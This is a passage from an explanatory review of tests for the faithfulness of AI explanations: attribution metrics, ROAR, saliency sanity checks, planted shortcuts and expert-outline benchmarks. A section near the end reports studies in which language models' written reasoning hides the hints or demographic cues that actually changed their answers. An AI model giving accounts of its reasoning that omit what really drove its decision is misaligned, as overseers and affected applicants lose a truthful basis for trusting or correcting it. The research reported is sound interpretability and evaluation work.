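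Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two one-word explanations of the refusal, "A" and "C", differently. Keeping only A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, while keeping only C lowers it to 0.4, so A is better by sufficiency. Removing A doesn't change the score, because B still triggers the same 0.5, but removing C lowers it by 0.4, so C is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because sufficiency measures how much of the score a feature produces by itself, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls without it.

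### Predicting how far the score will move

An attribution contains numbers as well as a ranking, so a test can ask whether the numbers are right. Infidelity, which Yeh and co-authors introduced in 2019, treats an attribution as a forecast:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a range the tester chooses. The drop in the model's output predicted from the attribution $\phi$ is $\phi^{\top}I$. When features are either present or absent, this is the sum of the removed features' contributions. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

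Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and co-authors, is more lenient. It asks only that the forecast rise and fall with the actual drop:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation}=\operatorname{Corr}_{S}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

where $S$ runs over randomly chosen groups of features of one fixed size. An attribution whose numbers are all twice too large does badly on infidelity but gets a perfect correlation.

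Both measures leave the tester to decide how many features to remove at a time. SHAP, with an empty application as the reference input, gives A and B 0.25 each and C 0.4. A cruder method called feature ablation removes each feature by itself and records the drop, which gives A and B nothing and C 0.4. Their infidelity is:

| Attribution to A, B, C | One feature removed | Two features removed |
|---|---|---|
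| SHAP: 0.25, 0.25, 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Feature ablation: 0, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0.083 |

Feature ablation wins the first test with a perfect score, although it gives no credit to the two reports that supply more than half of the total. It loses the second test because it does not predict that removing both A and B causes a drop of 0.5. The results vary even more with faithfulness correlation, which for SHAP is 1 when the tester removes single features and −1 when the tester removes pairs. The pair result is negative because removing A and B causes the largest drop of any pair, but their SHAP contributions add up to only 0.5, against 0.65 for either pair that includes C.

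### Removing or adding features in order

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking. For deletion, the tester removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, and records the score at each step. Insertion begins with an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. With $S_k$ as the $k$ top-ranked features out of $d$, the results are roughly the averages

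$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s(x^{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s(x^{S_k})$$

A good ranking makes the score fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, so deletion should be low and insertion high. For the refused applicant the two curves again favour different explanations:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
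|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.475 | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.575 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.575 |

No ranking of the three features does better on insertion than A, C, B, and none does worse on deletion.

The other measures in Shanklin and colleagues' list are variations. The area over the perturbation curve averages the drops in the model's score during deletion instead of the remaining scores. The prediction gap on important features adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the prediction. A companion measure adds noise to all the other features, where the change should be small.

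Reversals like these can occur in ordinary models. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature score that never falls when a feature is added, and three attributions for the same output, each the most faithful by a different measure. The first has the lowest infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), the second has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19, where lower is better), and the third has the highest comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14).

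### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

The toy lender has a sensible score for every combination of features, but a neural network may not. To "remove" part of a photograph, the tester has to replace it with something, such as grey pixels, and the network's training data probably included no photographs with grey holes. If the score then drops, the missing part may have mattered, or the unfamiliar grey pixels may have caused the drop.

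Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this confusion can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a network that classified 76.68% of the intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such damage.

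The values the tester substitutes also affect which explanation does better. For the refused applicant in the earlier loan example, setting each feature to zero changes the score by 3 for debt and 2 for missed payments, so an explanation that ranks debt first does better. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature changes the score by an average of 0.025 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, so an explanation that ranks missed payments first does better.

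Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. With zero as the filler, methods that account for a feature's value, such as Integrated Gradients, get the best deletion scores. With uniform noise, plain gradients score best, along with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on real networks, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the filler.

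Rankings by insertion were much steadier across 11 fillers, but Picard and colleagues argue that this is not a reason to prefer insertion. An insertion curve starts from a picture of only filler, and 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the picture was still far from anything in the training data. An explanation may therefore score well simply because it restores a recognisable picture quickly. For most of the fillers they checked, the network also predicted a class with high confidence when only filler was left, so the filler is often not neutral.

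A good filler removes information while keeping the picture familiar. None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and software that paints in a plausible background did not solve the problem. They propose computing a separate filler for each network, a picture to which the network's last hidden layer does not respond. They report that this filler balances the two goals better than existing ones.

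Developers can also train a model on inputs with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Masks are familiar to such a model and mark positions where information is missing, so its developers claim that removing words no longer produces strange inputs. This doesn't help a hospital or bank whose model wasn't trained on masked inputs.

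### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy was to let a new model get used to the damage. Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's top-ranked pixels, say 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images, five times over, because training results vary.
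4. Measure the new models' accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by a simple edge filter. Neither way of choosing depends on the model.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The test removed features in the order of a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until 75% of the features were gone and the test began removing the useful ones.

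On three large collections of photographs, the standard methods of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Only two methods clearly beat random removal. Both combine many noisy gradient maps, one by squaring them and the other by taking their variance.

Critics usually object that ROAR tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. In the earlier example, where two hospital databases hold the same potassium reading, a model may read only the first column, and a faithful explanation names that column. But if a tester removes that column and retrains, the new model can use the second column and lose no accuracy, which makes the faithful explanation look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one and that accuracy may not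 fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed. They reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

Other papers draw narrower conclusions from a good ROAR result. *GANMEX* (2020) treats it mainly as a sign that a method finds the key features of the dataset. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to any particular prediction. This limits its relevance to a refused applicant, who needs to know which variables mattered to their own prediction.

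Accuracy can also fall for reasons that have little to do with any model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of every picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, whereas a network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels. The rectangle therefore gets a far better ROAR score, although neither choice uses any knowledge of the model.

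Explanations that mark large connected areas therefore have an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from various methods, without consulting the model, and compared the ROAR results before and after. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later test designed to reduce ROAR's biases. Blurring cannot add information about the model to a map, but it can remove noise and make the existing information easier to use. Noise removal may account for part of the improvement, though it cannot explain the result with random rectangles.

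### How far explanations and tests disagree

Krishna and co-authors called conflicts between explanations of the same prediction the "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's group compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A lender can therefore change the reasons it gives by changing its software, though the loan example with two reference inputs showed that disagreement alone does not prove any of the explanations false.

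Shanklin and colleagues review evidence that the tests disagree with one another, which makes it hard to settle such conflicts with them. In 2020, Tomsett and co-authors applied reliability checks from psychological testing to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity. Barr and co-authors reported in 2023 that the disagreement problem extends to faithfulness measures. One 2025 paper concludes that some of the measures are too unreliable for real use, and another from that year raises doubts about whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal at all for graph neural networks, which process data about linked items.

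Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, provide numbers for the kind of data that banks and hospitals keep in tables. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation to three types of model on 32 datasets and scored the explanations with two measures of faithfulness. The Faithfulness Estimate compares attributions with the changes in prediction that follow when features change, much as faithfulness correlation does. Selectivity is a form of deletion curve. They sorted the models into ten groups by predictive performance, and these are the ranges of the group averages for cases that every model classified correctly:

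| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (1 is best) | Selectivity (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

The methods' scores differ widely on the first measure but are almost equal on the second, where their averages within any one group differ by about 0.04 at most. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well on the first measure because both change the input in similar ways. The toy lender is an extreme case of this, since ablation got a perfect score there for an attribution that ignored both default reports. LIME's low scores may also be partly due to its settings, including a very narrow neighbourhood.

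When Pereira and colleagues changed the inputs slightly, LIME was generally the most stable of the three explanation methods. Among models in the second-highest performance group, its explanations changed by 0.18 on average, compared with 1.36 for KernelSHAP. Stability differs from faithfulness, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable even if it didn't reflect how the model worked.

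Agreement between explanation methods is no better a guide to faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a film review was positive from 116 of these features, and explained that network with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method. The three sets of importance scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The importance scores correlated with the size of these shifts at only 0.20 to 0.28, and had no reliable correlation with their direction.

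The attributions in this experiment described the small network, while the measured shifts were in GPT-2's own output. That difference may explain some of the mismatch, so the low correlations do not prove that SHAP misdescribed the small network. They do show that three methods can largely agree with one another and still poorly predict what happens when somebody changes the input. The experiment used film reviews, and the result may not carry over to medical or credit models.

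### The three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement among tests is to be expected. In their framework, a test of a fixed model consists of three choices:

- a set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model;
- a rule for judging the model's response to each one;
- a way of combining the judgements into a single number.

Infidelity uses random changes to the input as its comparisons, scores each by the squared error of the forecast, and averages the scores. Faithfulness correlation instead records the forecast and the actual drop for each comparison, then computes the correlation between them. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use a single comparison. ROAR falls outside the framework because it retrains the model as well as changing the input.

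Researchers could disagree about a measure for three reasons. They might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, measure the same quantity with different errors, or share a general idea but fill in its details differently. Shanklin and colleagues think the last reason best explains the differences between the eight measures. All eight check a claim about the model against the model's own scores, but they check different claims. For example, "because of A" can mean that A is enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on A, and better measurement will not make these two interpretations agree.

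A test is therefore suitable only for a particular use, and whoever picks it should be able to defend each of the three choices. Shanklin and colleagues name three grounds for defending them: the form of the explanation and the question it answers, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of the disclosure. For US credit notices, these grounds helped to settle the reference input but not how to treat factors that act jointly.

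The framework helps less with fillers for images. In lending, each reference input corresponds to a different question that somebody might ask, but nobody asks why a photograph shows a dog rather than a grey rectangle or random noise. When switching fillers reverses a ranking, as in Picard and colleagues' experiments, the cause looks more like measurement error than a difference between two legitimate claims. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether changing the reference introduces measurement error or produces a different legitimate claim.

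### Where knowledge of the field can settle the choices

Domain knowledge is most useful for choosing the comparisons. If a loan officer knows that the two bureaus are reporting the same default, it makes no sense to remove one report and keep the other, so the officer would treat A and B as one factor. Keeping only the default leaves a score of 0.5, while keeping only debt leaves 0.4. Removing the default lowers the score by 0.5, while removing debt lowers it by 0.4. The default now ranks first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so the conflict is gone. If the reports concerned two separate defaults, the officer would have no such reason to combine them, and the conflict would remain.

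Restricting a test to realistic inputs also limits what it can show. A test that always changes the two potassium columns together cannot show which one the model uses. To find out, an engineer has to change one column alone and run the model on an input that would never occur in a working hospital.

The right test for an explanation depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Suppose a model refuses any application that has missed payments or one of certain serial numbers. For an applicant with both, removing the serial number changes nothing, so the serial number would score zero on comprehensiveness. An auditor looking for shortcuts should use sufficiency, which would show that the serial number alone is enough for a refusal. An applicant who suspects an error in the record wants to know whether correcting it would change the decision, which is a question about removal. Experts can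 describe these needs, but when the needs conflict, somebody has to decide which one the explanation should serve.

How to combine results has received less attention, and Shanklin and colleagues leave it for future work even in their own case study. An average can hide a few bad errors among many small ones. How much a bad error matters depends on its consequences, which doctors and lenders can judge better than software developers.

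Expert knowledge cannot show how a particular network reacts to an altered input. A radiologist can say that a scan without the tumour would show healthy tissue in its place rather than a grey patch, but someone has to test the network to find out whether it treats the edited scan as an ordinary one.

Experts could also spoil a test by choosing comparisons that favor their preferred explanation. The test would then measure expert agreement rather than faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues' framework prevents part of this by requiring testers to fix any reference information independently of the explanation and forbidding them from using the model's scores to pick the comparisons.

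## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

Suppose a neural network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why ordinary data cannot show whether an explanation method works. If the method highlights the lungs, nobody knows whether the network uses the lungs or the method has missed the timestamp.

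Experimenters build cases in which they know at least part of the right explanation. Some scramble a model's weights, which should change any explanation of what the model has learned. Others plant a shortcut in the training data so that the model learns to rely on it. Experimenters testing language models put a cue in the question and check whether the written explanation mentions it.

### Scrambling the model

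Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed a saliency map for a trained image classifier, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and recomputed the map for the same image. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and also randomized each layer on its own. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a method whose map stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned.

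They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed these tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in an image without using a model.

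The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. In the map of a bird photograph, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the reference input. If a handwritten digit has a black background and the reference is black, every background pixel gets a contribution of zero whatever the network, so the digit's shape shows up in every map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They also found that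 conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

Hatherley and colleagues report that critics of medical AI cite the 2018 test as evidence that post-hoc methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. The test supports that claim for guided backpropagation, but not for the methods that passed.

### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a saliency map can be correct even if it looks the same for a trained and an untrained network. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it, and a correct map of the trained network would highlight it too.

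Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps from a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, each picture contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to the model in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

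Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is largely example maps, and it leaves some doubt about guided backpropagation. In a follow-up study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) again found that a class of methods that modify the backward pass does not respond to the weights in a network's higher layers. Both findings could be right if these methods mostly reflect the lower layers, because Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks for which the lower layers of a trained network would differ from those of an untrained one.

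Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a different problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A "map" of random dots, redrawn each time, changes completely when the model changes, so it gets an excellent score despite containing no information. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 image classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should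 also stay similar.

Binder and colleagues replaced highly ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's output. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients on this measure, though the measure has its own biases, as the experiments with fillers showed. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the scrambling test but would use it only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

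Researchers still use this test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the layers of a new image classifier, finds that the maps change greatly, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues' example of random dots shows why that inference is too strong.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Adebayo and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a 2020 study. They pasted every bird in a collection of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network gave 97% of them the label of the animal they had been paired with in training. The attribution methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, all gave weight to the background. The methods were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The attribution maps for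 an image were very similar whether the network had been trained with the right or the wrong label, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained on such pictures can also score highly on the animals alone. The network may use the animals, the backgrounds or both, so an explanation that highlights only the background is not necessarily correct.

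Their own design closes this gap by altering the labels. For the X-rays, it has three steps:

1. Assign each image a new label at random, so that nothing in the original image predicts it.
2. Add a watermark to every image with the new label "cancer" and to no others.
3. Train a network and keep it only if it is highly accurate.

Without the watermark, no network could have an expected accuracy above 50%, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it. The experimenters can also keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. The best expected accuracy without the watermark is then $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a network that reliably exceeds this must be using the watermark.

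Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species, altering them with watermarks, blurring, pixel noise and changes of brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of an attribution should have fallen inside the area that the alteration could affect. None of the five methods, which included LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside the area when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

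The methods often worked better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can correctly answer "no cancer" because there is no watermark, but a map cannot easily highlight something missing, so it may mislead readers about the reason for a negative result. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

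Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were more than 97% accurate, so they must have relied on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text. Yet the words received only 10.3% of the attention weights on average over 11 training runs. Models built to select a rationale first and then classify from the selected words alone did much better, and most picked the right words almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained similar words that had no connection with the label, the models often selected some of those too. A person reading such a rationale would think that irrelevant words had influenced the result.

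### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In these experiments the tester knows where to look, but a hospital engineer checking a model before its release usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate a child's stage of development. As a shortcut, they added either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to only the training images of children before puberty.

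To check whether each model used the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with the shortcut. If more than 85% did, they called the model spurious. They called a model normal only if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and every class.

Then they compared saliency maps, again with a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The results for the tag in hand X-rays were:

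| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a tagged X-ray, against an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model against normal model, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

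The top row shows that the methods can find a visible tag if they are given a tagged image. But they also tend to mark the tag when the model ignores it, as the middle row shows. For the dog photographs, the normal model's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious model's was (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that the maps do not reveal a tag to someone who has only untagged images. But the scores are low for three of the methods, so the two models' maps did differ. An engineer who has no normal model for comparison can make little use of this difference, and two sound models trained separately might also produce different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of spurious and normal models, and its conclusions are more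 optimistic about the ability of some methods to expose an unknown shortcut.

The 2022 study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a user-defined concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than saliency maps. It failed to detect the blur even when the user tested for it, and it could not detect shortcuts that the user had not thought to define.

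To see whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible shortcuts and some were not. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
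|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who had not been warned, explanations lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, but no group clearly rejected it. Among those who had been warned, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected it. In the 2020 study, which had 54 participants, ratings of a model that relied on backgrounds varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. Participants did reject a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

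### Synthetic images and scans with known lesions

Stefan Haufe's research group builds test images from scratch. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), the class of an image depends on a four-block shape, like a Tetris piece, set against background noise. The right explanation is therefore the pixels of the shape. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. In some tests the experimenters smooth the noise, so that noise in a background pixel is correlated with noise inside a shape. The background pixel then becomes a suppressor variable, like the control reading in the blood-test example.

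According to *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for running such benchmarks, explanation methods scored worse because they wrongly highlighted these background pixels. The highlighting counts as wrong only because the pixels lie outside the shape. A model may use them to cancel noise, so a low score on these benchmarks does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

Later benchmarks more closely resemble medical imaging. The 2025 study also uses brain scans in which irregularly shaped artificial lesions lie among real anatomical variation. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) starts from scans of healthy people and uses generative models to insert lesions into marked areas. Every pixel outside the marked area stays identical to the healthy scan, so the location of the difference is known exactly.

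*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses unedited scans. In one of its tests, a network learned to predict the total volume of certain white-matter lesions from 44,990 brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The network predicted the volume closely ($R^2$ = 0.93), and the database already contained lesion maps against which the explanations could be checked. GradCAM consistently failed to locate the features that mattered, although it had passed the 2018 scrambling test. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, marked large areas unrelated to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. The study attributes the failures to the methods having been designed for everyday photographs, and recommends validating a method in the field where people will use it. The lesion maps were generated by software, so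 they may also contain errors.

### Planting a cue in a question to a language model

To test a written explanation, an experimenter can plant something in the prompt that changes the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and had them write out their reasoning before answering. Some prompts contained a remark suggesting a particular answer. In others, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)".

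When the cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning usually gave other reasons for the wrong answer. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

Models trained to reason at length before answering mention hints more often than other models do. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) inserted hints into exam questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning left out the hint in 75% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 61%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may not hold for their successors.

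In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) altered facts that belonged to the question, including patient details in medical exam questions, rather than adding an artificial cue such as an exam hint. A second language model listed the concepts in each question, such as a patient's age or a symptom, and wrote realistic versions in which one concept was changed or removed. The researchers measured how much each change affected the tested model's answers and how often its explanations named that concept as a reason. Faithful explanations should most often name the concepts that most affect the answers. On the medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer, and on questions about social stereotypes, some hid the influence of a person's identity.

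Hiring allows a similar test, because an experimenter can change an applicant's apparent race or sex without changing the qualifications. In *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report that several language models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, although the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

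In these experiments a person still has to choose what to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice for decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposes factors that might matter, and software creates applications with and without each one, then looks for factors that change the decisions but are not cited in the reasoning. Besides race and sex, it found some that the researchers had not specified, such as Spanish fluency and writing formality.

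An explanation that omits a cue can still be accurate in other respects. If a hint tips a close case, the medical facts the explanation cites may also have mattered. But a refused applicant who would have been accepted under another name has not been told the most important reason. The test also cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful, since one that mentions the cue may still misdescribe the rest of the computation.

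The omissions in these experiments were not deliberate, but people can also manipulate explanations so that they hide what a model uses.

### From planted answers to unknown ones

*AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings. It acknowledges that these may look primitive beside real data and networks, but presents them as a controlled laboratory for examining a method before deployment. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method finds it. A specialist can make the dry run more realistic by suggesting artefacts that occur in practice, such as hospital tags or scanner differences.

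A method that misses the planted feature in a test is a poor choice for the real model. Finding the feature is weaker evidence that the method will work there, because the methods that found the hospital tag did not reliably find the blurred background. Experimenters also tend to plant a single strong shortcut and ensure the model depends on it, whereas a hospital's model may combine many weak ones spread across the image. The hospital's model may also rely on an artefact that specialists did not think to plant, and a method that found all the planted ones could still miss it.

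## Comparisons of explanations with expert judgement

Planting a shortcut or a cue gives experimenters a known answer, but usually only in a case they have altered. For models that learned from ordinary hospital data, researchers often use experts as the standard. Specialists mark what matters in a case, such as the diseased area of an X-ray, and researchers score an explanation by how closely it matches the marks. They can score explanations the same way against the passages that lawyers pick out of court cases. The score measures agreement with experts, although people often read a high score as a sign of faithfulness too.

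Two scores are common for images. The first is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the area that the saliency map marks and $B$ is the expert's outline. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and the map marks 150, of which 50 lie inside the outline, the two areas together cover 200 pixels and the score is 0.25. The second score, the hit rate, is the share of cases in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. A map can do well on one score and badly on the other, for example if its brightest point is inside the outline but the marked area is far too large.

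### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven saliency methods, including GradCAM and Integrated Gradients. They trained their networks to recognise findings using only labels for whole X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings in the test images (nine abnormalities, plus support devices such as tubes). Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two served as a human benchmark.

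GradCAM generally did best of the seven methods but fell short of the radiologists' benchmark. Its overlap was about a quarter lower on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The largest gap in overlap was for lung lesions, at 76%. GradCAM did worst when a finding was small, had a complicated shape or appeared in several places. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and consolidation, two findings that affect areas of lung tissue.

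The results for support devices show why these scores are hard to interpret. The network detected the devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or it may have used the device while GradCAM highlighted the wrong area. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault.

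They scored the maps only on X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, so that the network's mistakes would not lower the maps' scores. This is fair, but it leaves out false alarms, which are among the cases most likely to reveal that the network relies on a shortcut.

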